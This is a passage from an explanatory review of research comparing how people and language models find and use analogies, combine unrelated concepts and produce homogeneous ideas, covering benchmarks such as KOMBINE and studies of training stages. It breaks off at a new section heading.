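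They first blocked the model's attention from the last position in the text to each earlier part in turn. Blocking "Persuasion" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. The model therefore seems to collect the information it needs from the first pair at the name "Jane Austen".

Next, they translated the activations at these positions into words. Facts about the individual items, such as who Jane Austen was, appeared about as often before wrong answers as before right ones. The relation between the items, "author of", appeared much less often before wrong answers. This fits the idea that the model works out a relation rather than just associating one name with another.

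The last two experiments looked separately at how models work out the relation and how they apply it. The researchers took problems that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from a problem it had got right, such as a different book and its author. This corrected between 32.3 and 38.4 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model. When the answer was still wrong, they copied the activations from the second item ("Jane Austen") to the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy. This corrected 25.9 to 38.1 per cent of the remaining errors. In Gemma, the two changes together corrected 61.9 per cent of the original errors.

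The second change added no new facts to the prompt, so some errors must have occurred because the relation was present in the model but didn't reach the place where it was needed. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually find it hard to work out the relation but fairly easy to apply it. However, they didn't give people the same problems. The figures are also best cases, because the researchers tried copying between many combinations of layers and reported the one that worked best. The first experiment covered only three relations.

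Lee and colleagues also studied stories, using a test like Gentner's. They asked instruction-tuned versions of similar models to choose between a story with the same structure as the original and one with similar nouns. They counted the pairs of words, one from each story, that were each other's closest match in the model's activations. For a story about water in a house and one about air in the lungs, "water" might pair with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When a model chose correctly, the original had more such pairs with the analogous story than with the look-alike, especially in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the original usually had more pairs with the look-alike.

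This is close to the one-to-one matching in Gentner's theory, and the errors resemble the human tendency to rely on surface similarity. But the evidence is only correlational, because Lee and colleagues did not change the pairings to see whether the model's choice would change too.

### How a model might learn to make analogies

Two studies from 2026 used small artificial tasks to find out how this ability could arise in training. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny one-layer model on facts about two groups of made-up items. The relations within one group exactly matched those within the other, much as electrons orbit the nucleus like planets around the sun in the old picture of the atom. The model then had to name an item's counterpart in the other group without having seen that pair in training.

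The model first memorised the facts it was given, then learned to chain two facts together, and only later learned to name counterparts. It represents each item as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space, and during training the two groups took on the same arrangement in that space. The model then found an item's counterpart by adding the same list of numbers each time. In an invented example with two numbers per item, the sun might be at (1, 2) and the planet at (4, 2), with the nucleus at (1, 6) and the electron at (4, 6). Adding (0, 4) turns the sun into the nucleus and the planet into the electron, so a model that has learned this step from one pair can apply it to the other.

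The small model failed to learn analogies when there were too few kinds of relation to tell the items apart, and making it larger sometimes made learning worse. The researchers then gave similar puzzles to Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the later layers, the activations for counterparts moved closer together as the correct answer became more likely. This suggests that real models may use a similar method, though the researchers caution that most of their evidence is correlational. The small model also had an advantage that people rarely have, because every question included a special symbol that served as a hint to look for a counterpart in the other group.

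The other study, *Feature Resemblance* by Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), examines a simpler kind of analogy. If chairs and sofas are both used for resting, and sofas are furniture, then chairs are probably furniture too. Xu and colleagues proved that a highly simplified model can learn to make this inference, because training gives things with shared properties similar internal representations. Anything the model then learns about one of these things carries over to the others.

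The order of training mattered. The simplified model could make the inference if it learned what the two things had in common before it learned the extra fact. If it learned the extra fact first, it still learned every fact but didn't connect them. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained existing models on everyday facts. Qwen-3, with 8 billion parameters, made the right inference 84 per cent of the time if it learned all the facts together, 75 per cent if the extra fact came last and 34 per cent if the similarity came last. Pretraining is probably closer to learning the facts together, because it normally mixes facts from many sources.

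Chairs and sofas are obviously similar, so this is closer to what Gentner calls literal similarity than to the analogy between the fortress and the tumour. But this is the only one of these studies in which the model has to draw the source of the analogy from its weights rather than from the prompt. A model that has learned all the facts but doesn't connect them is a little like the students who had memorised the fortress story.

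### Objects first, relations later

The best evidence on current models comes from *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026), which uses a picture test that psychologists have given to children and apes. The model sees two pictures with the same made-up name, each showing three shapes in a pattern such as small, large, small. It then chooses which of two new pictures should get that name. One has the same pattern with new shapes, and the other has the old shapes in a different pattern. Young children tend to choose the old shapes, but people increasingly choose the pattern as they get older.

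GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 43 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 32 per cent, rising to 100 and 83 per cent when prompted to think step by step. On a harder relation, whether the pictures showed equal numbers of things, GPT-5.4 chose the relational match 82.5 per cent of the time. The strongest models therefore no longer prefer surface similarity on a simple test, though the test has only two options and gives the model all the information it needs.

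In the early layers of the larger open models, pictures with the same objects had similar activations, while in later layers pictures with the same pattern did. The smallest Qwen3.5 model did not show this shift, and it chose the pattern only half the time. In a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, switching off the three attention heads that most favoured the pattern reduced the model's direct answers to chance. The model still scored 100 per cent when it reasoned step by step, so written reasoning must use a different mechanism to reach the same answer.

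People also start with surface similarity when they search memory and rely more on structure when they judge a match. The resemblance is suggestive but limited, because surface similarity affects which memories come to people's minds at all. These models already have both pictures in context, and their early layers don't prevent the later ones from comparing the pictures' patterns.

### Finding a source without a hint

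Few studies directly test whether models find a remote source unprompted. The experiments above either put the source in the prompt or indicate that there is something to match. Liu and colleagues compared people and models using random sources of inspiration, but they also supplied those sources. In February 2025, Holyoak wrote that no AI had yet advanced knowledge by spontaneously noticing an analogy between two situations. He argued that models only solved analogy problems that people posed.

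Holyoak was saying that no example was known, not reporting an experimental result, and models have become much stronger since. People also do poorly at noticing analogies. As few as one in 15 of Gick and Holyoak's students may have noticed the analogy when the story was mixed in with others. A fair test would measure how often models and people notice analogies under the same conditions.

Such a test would need a new problem, because the radiation problem is too famous. It would also have to separate sources given earlier in the same chat from sources learned in training. A model would have an advantage with a story from much earlier in the chat, because attention can reach the exact words while a person has to remember them. A source learned in training would have to come from the model's weights, and the wording of the problem might make it harder to retrieve. A question about tumours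 and rays makes medical words more likely, just as it makes people think of medicine, so a story about a general's army might not come up. We therefore don't know whether models share the human preference for look-alikes at this step, although the errors that Lee and colleagues found suggest that they might.

Asking a model for an analogy doesn't show whether it would look for one without being told to. A user who types "what is this problem like?" has already told the model to look for a source in another field. That is more help than the students with a 92 per cent success rate had, since they knew only that one of three stories might be useful.

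## How do people and models combine unrelated things?

Most of Gick and Holyoak's students did not think of using the fortress story until someone hinted that it might help. In two studies from 2026, researchers gave people and models two things that have little to do with each other, such as a pickle and a car, and asked them to make something new out of the pair. Because nobody had to find a source, the results show more directly what people and models do with one.

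### Borrowing from a random source

Liu and colleagues asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for ten everyday products, including a backpack, a sofa, a car and a chef's knife. Half of the human ideas came from people who had to draw on a random source for each product, such as an octopus, a hospital or a sandwich. They described a property of the source and turned it into a feature of the product. The other people got no source, and instead named a need that the product didn't meet and suggested a way to meet it. The models, which included o3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, did both tasks.

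This produced 1,400 ideas from people and 1,400 from models. To hide differences in style, the researchers had o3 rewrite every idea as one or two plain sentences that didn't mention the source. About 900 other people then rated the ideas from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether they were worth investing in.

A random source raised the average originality of human ideas from 2.57 to 2.93, but on average the models' ideas were no more original with a source than without one. Models still scored higher than people on both tasks, although Llama 3.3's lead was too small to be reliable when it and people both had a source. With a source, o3 averaged 3.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.76.

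Liu and colleagues measured how far apart each product and source were by comparing the Wikipedia articles about them. More distant pairs led to more original ideas from both people and models. Almost any source made people's ideas more original, and distant sources helped more. Models as a group did worse with a nearby source than with none, and never clearly gained from a distant one. Only o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 clearly gained from distant sources. Their ideas were 0.12 points more original with a source than without one for the more distant half of the pairs, and 0.24 points more original for the most distant tenth.

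The last figure is uncertain. Each model seems to have contributed one idea per pair, so the most distant tenth contains only about 20 ideas from these two models. The researchers also chose them because they had the highest scores, which were based partly on the task with sources. Choosing them this way makes a gain from sources a little easier to find.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a source helps when it leads someone to ideas further from the product than they would have reached anyway. Without one, people tended to stay close to the product. For example, one person proposed a TV that comes with a towel for wiping the screen. Models may already move further from the product, so a source close to it adds little and may even hold them back.

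Pairs that led people to more original ideas also tended to lead models to more original ideas, with a correlation of 0.44. An octopus and a car worked well for both. One person imagined a car that drives, climbs and swims on eight tentacles, and o3 proposed tiny suction pads that would let a car park on a steep wall. A sneaker and a sofa mostly led to ideas for extra cushioning.

### Green paint or scratch repair

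People and models also borrowed different things from the same source. Asked for a car inspired by a pickle, many people borrowed its looks and proposed bumpy green paint. The models tended to borrow the way brine keeps a pickle from rotting. One model proposed a car with tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches and prevent corrosion. In the terms of structure-mapping theory, the paint carries over a surface feature and the capsules carry over a causal relation, in which a liquid protects something from decay.

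One of the researchers scored all 1,400 ideas that had a source on a scale from 1 (borrowed only an appearance) to 5 (borrowed only a mechanism or principle). Most human ideas scored near the bottom and most of the models' ideas near the top.

This is the study's most interesting result, but it depends on a single coder's judgement. Liu and colleagues present a cactus-inspired backpack with a thorny texture to deter thieves as a case of borrowing looks, but it arguably borrows a function, since a cactus's spines also deter animals. The researchers also looked for the difference in the wording of the ideas. With a source, people used barely more words that evoke sights, sounds and movements than models did (the averages were 3.11 and 3.07). Without a source, models used more.

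Borrowing surface features from a source seems to have made the human ideas less useful. Liu and colleagues compared the most original tenth of the human ideas with the most original tenth of the models' ideas. Without a source, the human ideas were less original than the models' but about equally useful. With a source, they were about as original as the models' but scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness and 0.60 points lower for being worth investing in. A desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

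The depth of borrowing probably explains only part of this gap. Among human ideas, each extra point of depth went with 0.21 more points of usefulness, so even a two-point difference in depth would predict a gap of about 0.4 points. Some people may also have been having fun. The vinegar desk follows the instructions, which asked people to turn a property of a pickle into a feature of a desk.

The raters were ordinary consumers, who can say whether they would want a product but not always whether it would work. For example, capsules of brine would probably damage the car they were meant to protect, because salt water makes steel rust faster. An engineer might therefore rate some of the models' ideas lower than the public did. The seven models also date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may use sources differently. Finally, Liu and colleagues saw only finished ideas, not the ones that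 people or models considered and rejected. Someone who proposed green paint may have thought of preservation first, and a model that proposed preservation may have considered the paint.

### Three ways to combine

KOMBINE, the benchmark by Schapiro and colleagues, has separate tasks for association, analogy and blending, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for one kind of combination. The latest version compares 35 models with 75 people. The pairs of things to combine come from a pool of 283 familiar things, such as bread, black holes and democracy. The pool covers 21 fields, and the two things in a pair always come from different fields.

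In the association task, the answer is a chain of statements connecting two given things. Someone given penicillin and cheese could write that penicillin comes from *Penicillium* moulds and that *Penicillium* moulds ripen blue cheese. The answer is valid only if every link is true. It scores higher if neighbouring links are far apart in meaning and few others thought of them.

In the analogy task, the solver is given two fields and writes a chain of true statements about each, with the same relations in the same order. The solver then picks something that exists in one field but has no counterpart in the other, and invents the counterpart. Given democracy and banking, Claude Fable 5.1 invented a "legitimacy stress test", which simulates a recall election much as a bank's stress test simulates a financial crisis.

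The theory of conceptual blending comes from Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner. *Evaluating Creative Generative AI with Conceptual Blending* (2026), by Xi, Cheng and colleagues, including Turner, describes four parts: two "input spaces", a "generic space" containing what they share, and a "blended space". Only some features of each input pass into the blend, which then develops properties that neither input had.

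KOMBINE's example is a cyborg, and the generic space is "a functional system whose parts can fail and be replaced". The cyborg's self-regulation draws on both homeostasis in organisms and feedback in machines. It also has a property of its own, which is that surgeons can replace its parts without waiting for tissue to heal. Listing features of organisms alongside features of machines doesn't count as a blend.

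Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about where analogy ends and blending begins. Both require someone to match the structure of two things.

### Valid answers and shared abstractions

Models found valid combinations much more often than people did. The table gives the percentage of valid answers on each task.

| Task | People | Average model | Weakest model | Best model |
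|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 22.1% | 59.0% | 29.8% | 77.6% |
| Analogy | 32.9% | 53.4% | 26.7% | 86.7% |
| Blending | 12.8% | 43.4% | 6.7% | 83.3% |

Analogies were easier than associations for people but harder for models. People outperformed three of the 35 models on analogies and one on blends. The strongest recent models did not always score highest. On the overall score, which also counts surprise and originality, GPT-6 Astra came second, but Claude Fable 5.1 came 13th, behind the older Claude Opus 4.6, which came third. Each model seems to have attempted only 30 analogies and 30 blends, so small differences between models don't mean much.

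Invalid answers score zero for originality, so people's low totals don't show that their valid answers were unoriginal. Dividing people's originality score on the association task by their share of valid answers gives about 0.35, compared with 0.32 for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model on the task. The comparison is rough because Schapiro and colleagues measured the originality of human answers against other people's answers and that of models' answers against other models'. But it suggests that people scored lower mainly because they found valid connections less often, not because their connections were less original.

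Blending was the hardest task for both groups. For models, the main obstacle was finding the generic space, meaning something that both inputs really share. Schapiro and colleagues call this obstacle an "abstraction bottleneck". Once a model had found a valid generic space, its blend was coherent 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with only about 60 per cent for people by the same calculation.

One of the pairs was photosynthesis and bread. Claude Fable 5.1 described both as a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange. That is true of bread, where yeast produces the gas, but gas exchange doesn't create the air spaces in a leaf. Among the leading models, only Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer the judges accepted. It said that something activates an inert substance, which rises into a structured product rich in energy. The judges' decision is debatable, because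 dough rises but nothing in photosynthesis rises in the same sense.

Schapiro and colleagues suggest that a blend might be harder than an analogy because the solver has to construct a new description that fits both things. In an analogy, the solver can describe one thing using a structure that the other already has.

### Repeated inventions

The models did well on validity but often invented nearly the same thing. Given opera and documentary film, Claude Fable 5.1 invented a "testimony opera" and Gemini 3.7 Flash a "docu-opera". Both used archival footage and took their melodies from the pitch of recorded speech.

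Schapiro and colleagues counted such cases by comparing the properties of all 2,070 concepts that the models had invented. They treated two properties as the same if they were closer in meaning than 99 per cent of all pairs of properties. By this standard, 19.9 per cent of the inventions shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same starting pair. The figure was 37.3 per cent for blends and 2.6 per cent for analogies. Models from the same company were more than twice as likely to repeat each other as models from different companies, although OpenAI's models were an exception.

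The difference between blends and analogies may come partly from the task. A blend is supposed to keep features of both inputs, so two models blending opera with documentary film will naturally both mention singing and footage. An analogy starts from something the model chooses, which leaves more room for inventions to differ. The overall figure also depends on how many models take part, because each additional model is another chance of a match. Schapiro and colleagues did not calculate the rate for people, so we can't conclude from this figure that people would repeat each other less.

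People and models drew on different material. People more often used everyday objects, conditions and feelings, such as "rock", "happiness" and "love", and linked them with phrases such as "leads to" and "is like". Models more often named people and places, such as Galileo and London, and linked them with phrases such as "wrote" and "studied by". The differences were moderate. On associations, for example, people's links expressed motion 7.6 percentage points more often than models' links, and models named people 5.2 points more often.

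Some of this probably reflects the instructions, since the models' prompt asked for rare, specific concepts and for standard names. Schapiro and colleagues see the difference as a reason for people and models to work together. That would help only if the human material also led to good combinations, and in this study it usually didn't.

### How fair is the comparison?

KOMBINE uses language models as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone decided whether the statements in associations and analogies were true, and a panel of three models judged the rest. One of the researchers checked the panel by rating 60 analogies and blends without knowing which model had written them or what the panel had decided. The researcher agreed with the panel's majority on 66 per cent of 150 judgements. They agreed on 75 per cent of the 96 judgements where the panel was unanimous, but only about half of the 54 where it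 was split.

The ranking of models hardly changed when Schapiro and colleagues kept only the answers on which the panel was unanimous. This supports the comparison between models but not the comparison with people, because language models tend to favor text written by language models, and a judge might well treat a person's loose phrase, such as "music is like love", as a false statement. Liu and colleagues avoided these problems by using human raters and rewriting all the ideas in one style.

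The human sample is another limitation. The 75 participants were members of the public, and Schapiro and colleagues expect that scientists or artists might do better. Each participant worked through 15 unusual items with strict rules. Skipped items scored zero, so the human rates treat giving up the same as trying and failing. The gaps on association and blending are too large for these problems to explain entirely, but the true gaps may well be smaller.

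### Effort, knowledge and the senses

The simplest explanation for the difference in borrowing is that people didn't try very hard. Liu and colleagues tested this by telling several models to answer like a lazy person who doesn't think much. The answers got shorter but still mostly borrowed functions. However, a model given this instruction is imitating a style, and may not be searching any less.

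The people who got no source are better evidence against a general lack of effort. They came from the same pool and produced the same number of ideas, and their most original ideas were as useful as the models'. A general lack of effort should have made those ideas worse too. Still, finding a use for a pickle in a car takes more thought than noticing that a car lacks something, and a person with ten such tasks might settle for using the pickle's colour. Liu and colleagues could test this by paying people for useful ideas. Effort probably matters more in KOMBINE, where the rules were harder to follow.

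Models also have more knowledge to draw on. Liu and colleagues estimate that a person meets at most about 1.7 billion words by the age of 60, whereas three of their models learned from 15 to 18 trillion tokens, thousands of lifetimes' worth. This fits the finding that models gained nothing from nearby sources. It is also relevant to KOMBINE's association task, which requires knowing true facts that connect distant fields. In Schapiro and colleagues' study of creativity tests, models' scores on an earlier version of KOMBINE correlated at 0.61 with their scores on the general exam MMLU-Pro, but that exam measures reasoning as well as knowledge.

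Differences in knowledge are a weaker explanation for the green paint, since most people know that pickling preserves food and that a cactus stores water. They also don't explain why o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the models that gained from distant sources. Liu and colleagues point out that if these models did better because they knew more, an outside source should have helped them less. They may instead be better at using a source once they have it.

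Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that people learn about the world through their senses, while models learn mostly from text. Most people have seen and tasted many pickles but have rarely read about fermentation, so the colour and texture come to mind first. Writers seldom mention that pickles are green, but they often explain how to make them and why they keep.

If this is right, people who can't see should also think more about functions and less about looks. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), by Mamus, Speed and colleagues, describes an earlier study that gives this idea some support. Blind people in that study listed fewer perceptual features of objects than sighted people did, and more about the objects' contexts. For a pencil, they were less likely to say that it is cylindrical and more likely to mention paper. But the paper's own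 comparison of 30 blind and 30 sighted people supports the idea less. The features the two groups listed showed much the same knowledge and differed mainly in finer details, particularly for animals.

Direct evidence from models is also mixed. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reports that models that learned from language alone had a poor grasp of sensory and motor qualities but a better grasp of emotion. *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3* (2022) is an early comparison of the features that GPT-3 and people list for everyday objects. GPT-3's lists had more functional features than one set of human lists, but overall the types of features did not obviously differ, and both people and GPT-3 listed mostly general facts.

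*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) more recently tested 21 models on abstract words. In one experiment, the models gave four properties or associations for each of 293 nouns such as "justice". A person might connect "art" with a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Models listed more word associations than people and fewer emotions and inner states. They also tended to attach each type of property to different words than people did. The best model's pattern had a correlation of only about 0.38 with the human pattern, compared with an expected 0.97 or so between two groups of people.

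The models mentioned about as many sensory properties as people did, but fewer feelings. The senses explanation would lead us to expect fewer sensory properties. The models were much closer to people when the researchers asked them directly how strongly words related to colour, touch, emotion and so on. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.87. So models have much of this knowledge but don't use it in the same way when they answer freely.

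Liu and colleagues found something similar when they told models to answer as an artist attentive to how things look and feel. The models began to propose pickle-green cars too. The models already knew that pickles are green, but before the prompt they had drawn on other knowledge.

Brain imaging links mental imagery to combining concepts, so Schapiro and colleagues suggest that models might also find blending hard because they lack lived experience. But the people in their study, who had that experience, found valid blends far less often than the models did.

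Some of the models' preference for functions may come from post-training. Chlapanis and colleagues found that base models were moderately closer to people than instruction-tuned models were. However, the base models needed examples in their prompts, which may have shifted their answers. The models in Liu and colleagues' study were all instruction-tuned, and developers train such models to give answers that people find helpful. That training might well lead a model to choose scratch repair over green paint, even if it knew what a pickle looks like.

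## Why do models' ideas resemble one another?

In KOMBINE, models often invented nearly the same concept from the same starting pair. Researchers have found similar repetition in models' product ideas, stories and web pages, though people who judge them one at a time often rate them at least as original as human work.

Both findings can be true, just as a model can score well on the Divergent Association Task while giving nearly the same list every time. Suppose fifty people ask a model for a new use for a fork, and it suggests a wind chime to all of them. A judge who sees one of those answers may call it original, but together the fifty people have only one idea.

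### Original ideas from a narrow pool

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, measured originality and variety on the same answers. They gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models, and based their main comparison on seven models from seven different developers. (The journal *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.)

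On the Alternative Uses Test, models scored slightly higher than people for originality (0.711 against 0.696), measured by how far each use was in meaning from the object. But the models' lists were more alike. When whole lists for the same object were compared, the average distance was 0.459 between two models and 0.738 between two people. Models also varied less than people on the Divergent Association Task (0.665 against 0.819) and on a test in which respondents write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before (0.534 against 0.835).

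Some of this gap comes from the way models phrase things. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, which leave no room for shared grammar, the distance between models rose to 0.708 and the distance between people to 0.850. That halved the gap. Using models from different companies made little difference. Five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 across companies.

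Stories show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people wrote for a Reddit writing forum. According to both human judges and automatic methods, the models' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did. The strongest models in particular tended towards a generic plot that was close to many individual human stories.

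The most recent evidence comes from web design. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and human designers the same 160 briefs for screens such as dashboards and settings pages. A program rated how different two designs were, from 0 to 1. For the same brief, two designs by models from different companies scored 0.592 on average, compared with 0.764 for a model's design and a human's. Every model met more than 90 per cent of the requirements, so they weren't failing at the task. Claude Opus 5.5 met 99.2 per cent, slightly more than the human designers (98.0 per cent).

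The two briefs in each pair had the same goal but were for different kinds of business, so a designer had a reason to do something new the second time. A model's two designs for such a pair differed by 0.581 on average, and the two human designs by 0.902. Even when the same model designed screens for two unrelated tasks, the difference was only 0.811. GPT-6 Astra's designs were the least like those of other models (0.646) but changed the least from one business to another (0.472), so it seems to have a distinctive style that it uses for nearly everything.

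The comparison with human designers is somewhat unfair to the models. Several designers produced the human work, so the two designs in a pair may have come from different people. The designers also adapted examples from public design libraries, which probably added variety. The 0.764 figure measures how much people's designs differ from models' designs, not how much people's designs differ from each other. Rusia and colleagues all work for a company that sells AI design tools.

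### How similar is too similar?

The best-known study of this effect is Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Hivemind*. They sent 100 open-ended requests from real chats to 25 models, 50 times each per model. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. In the study's most quoted example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers formed two visible groups on a two-dimensional plot, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

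Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are less dramatic than they look. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length, so comparing them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1, makes 0.8 seem more extreme than it is. (Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as only a guide to the scale.) A better comparison is between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of them exceed 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of all pairs exceeded 0.8, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison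 suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the metaphors by what they compared time to. In the original data, 90 per cent of answers used a river, 4.5 per cent a thief and 3.3 per cent something to do with weaving. So the models had one dominant answer and many rare ones, rather than two main ones. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics in the study.

Their most important objection is that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. People have described time as a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most would do so if a researcher asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this by collecting answers from online workers, but dropped the data because they suspected that most came from language models.

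### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

A study of product ideas avoids both problems, because it compares a model with people and doesn't depend on embeddings. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each. The people entered one idea at a time and could see their earlier ones. Another 22 people had been excluded for spending more than a tenth of the session away from the survey page, to keep out ideas from chatbots. The researchers then ran 99 separate GPT-4o sessions in the same way, with each request including the model's earlier ideas from that session.

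Deng and colleagues distrusted embeddings because they measure wording as well as meaning. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because they were worded differently. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. The researchers therefore had a language model label each idea with one of nine fitness goals, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms, which gives 810 possible combinations. For example, a portable set of dumbbells for holidays is labelled as strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

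The 99 people covered 208 combinations and the 99 GPT-4o sessions covered 89. A second model also labelled the ideas, and its labels matched the first model's 77 per cent of the time. With the second model's labels, the gap was slightly wider, 224 to 90.

The same data show that some embedding measures exaggerate the gap between people and GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues calculated the gap on five measures, dividing each result by the typical variation between samples to make the measures comparable. The three based on categories gave gaps of 5.0 to 6.8. One embedding measure, the average similarity of each idea to all the others, gave 16.4, which is two to three times as large. Another, which counts clusters of near-identical ideas, gave 4.6. People's ideas were more varied on all five measures.

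### Where sessions start and how far they move

A set of ideas can be narrow because everyone starts with similar ideas or because nobody moves far from their first ideas. To separate these causes, Deng and colleagues began by comparing only first ideas. In random groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, while those from GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7.

They then measured movement by counting how many new categories each idea added to a session. This "exploration rate", which can't exceed 3 because each idea has three labels, was 1.020 for people and 1.023 for GPT-4o. People and the model therefore stayed about equally close to their own earlier ideas, a form of the fixation that psychologists have found in designers who see an example.

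The equal rates don't show that people and models get stuck for the same reason, and other models didn't match people so closely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 0.895, clearly lower than people's. The rate also counts only what is new within a session. Two sessions can each cover many categories and still cover the same ones. GPT-4o's sessions evidently did this, since their 990 ideas produced only 89 combinations.

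First ideas were even less varied in GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026. The first ideas from ten of its sessions covered only 4.2 categories. Each idea is labeled with exactly three categories, so ten ideas of the same kind would cover 3, and most sessions must therefore have begun with nearly the same kind of product. Deng and colleagues suggest that newer models' first ideas may be becoming less varied because developers now train the models harder for reliability. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's first ideas covered 9.1 categories, slightly more than GPT-4o's, so the trend may not be general.

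### One pool of knowledge or many

Deng and colleagues attribute the difference in first ideas to what they call knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a tiny and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a group of people starts from many different places. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might think of an app that plans hikes along migration routes, and a programmer who dislikes exercise might think of turning workouts into a game. A model has learned from the writing of millions of people, but every session draws on the same weights. According to Deng and colleagues, training merges all those points of view into one distribution, and the model's answers reflect the centre of that distribution.

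Merging alone can't explain the result. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people would think first of a fitness tracker, 30 would think of a home exercise machine, and the other 20 would each think of something different. If a model learned these proportions exactly and chose at random according to them, its first ideas in 100 sessions would be as varied as those of another 100 people. About 20 of them would come from the unusual 20 per cent.

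The unusual ideas disappear only if something sharpens the distribution. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If we treat each product as a single choice, the tracker rises from 50 to about 73 per cent, the machine falls from 30 to about 26 per cent, and the other 20 ideas together drop from 20 to less than 1 per cent. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, which doesn't sharpen the distribution, so the narrowing must have happened before temperature was applied.

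### What each stage of training contributes

The usual explanation is post-training. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B wrote far less varied word lists than the base version, which supports this. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied when the narrowing begins. They used four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, whose developers had saved a copy after each stage of post-training. Besides the usual training on examples and human preferences, these models had a third stage, which rewarded answers that a program can check.

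The models' answers to Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests were already very similar after the first stage, when the models had only seen examples, and the later stages made them only slightly more similar. Preference training, which many researchers have blamed for the similarity, therefore seems to have caused little of it, at least in these models. It is still unclear whether the examples created the similarity or brought out something that was already in the base model.

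Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these taught the model to write metaphors in the form "X is a Y", and none of them mentioned the five topics the researchers planned to test or the comparisons they expected. After training, the model still had a favourite comparison for four of the five topics. The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples and checked whether the model picked it up.

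The result depended on which comparisons the base model already favoured. If the added metaphor used the most common comparison for its topic, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the model's answers, depending on the topic. If it used the sixth most common, that comparison appeared in 1 to 12 per cent. If it compared its topic to food, such as time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. The researchers had to repeat the sandwich five to seven times in the training examples before the model began to use it.

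Finally, they tested three base models. When they asked Llama to continue the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it produced a wide range of comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text, so it read like the start of a chatbot's reply. Llama now compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85 per cent, and Qwen3 did so in 76 per cent.

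Fortier and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes models' ideas similar, and that post-training reveals and strengthens this similarity. Their evidence is good, but it also shows that the base model had variety. A base model can continue a poem, a forum argument or a child's homework, with different habits for each. A few words can push it towards the habits of a helpful assistant, and post-training makes those habits its default. Post-training may not have created the most common ideas, but it is the reason users so rarely see the unusual ones.

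Some of the sameness in base models may come from chatbots. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others before its answers converged, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text may have included more assistant-style writing, but they didn't examine any pretraining text. Their training experiments also covered only one small model, one task and five topics, and used far fewer examples than commercial developers do.

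Sampling plays a smaller part. Developers and researchers often discard the least likely tokens at each step, for example by choosing only among the most likely ones that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. Jiang and colleagues did this in their main test. It removes the rare continuations that might lead to a rare idea. But sampling more loosely doesn't help much. Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5, and the number of combinations rose only from 89 to 97. At 2, the text was often garbled. Hatzel also found that changing the temperature did little for stories. If a model gives the tracker nearly all the probability, the tracker remains far more likely than any alternative after a moderate rise in temperature.

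### Asking as somebody else

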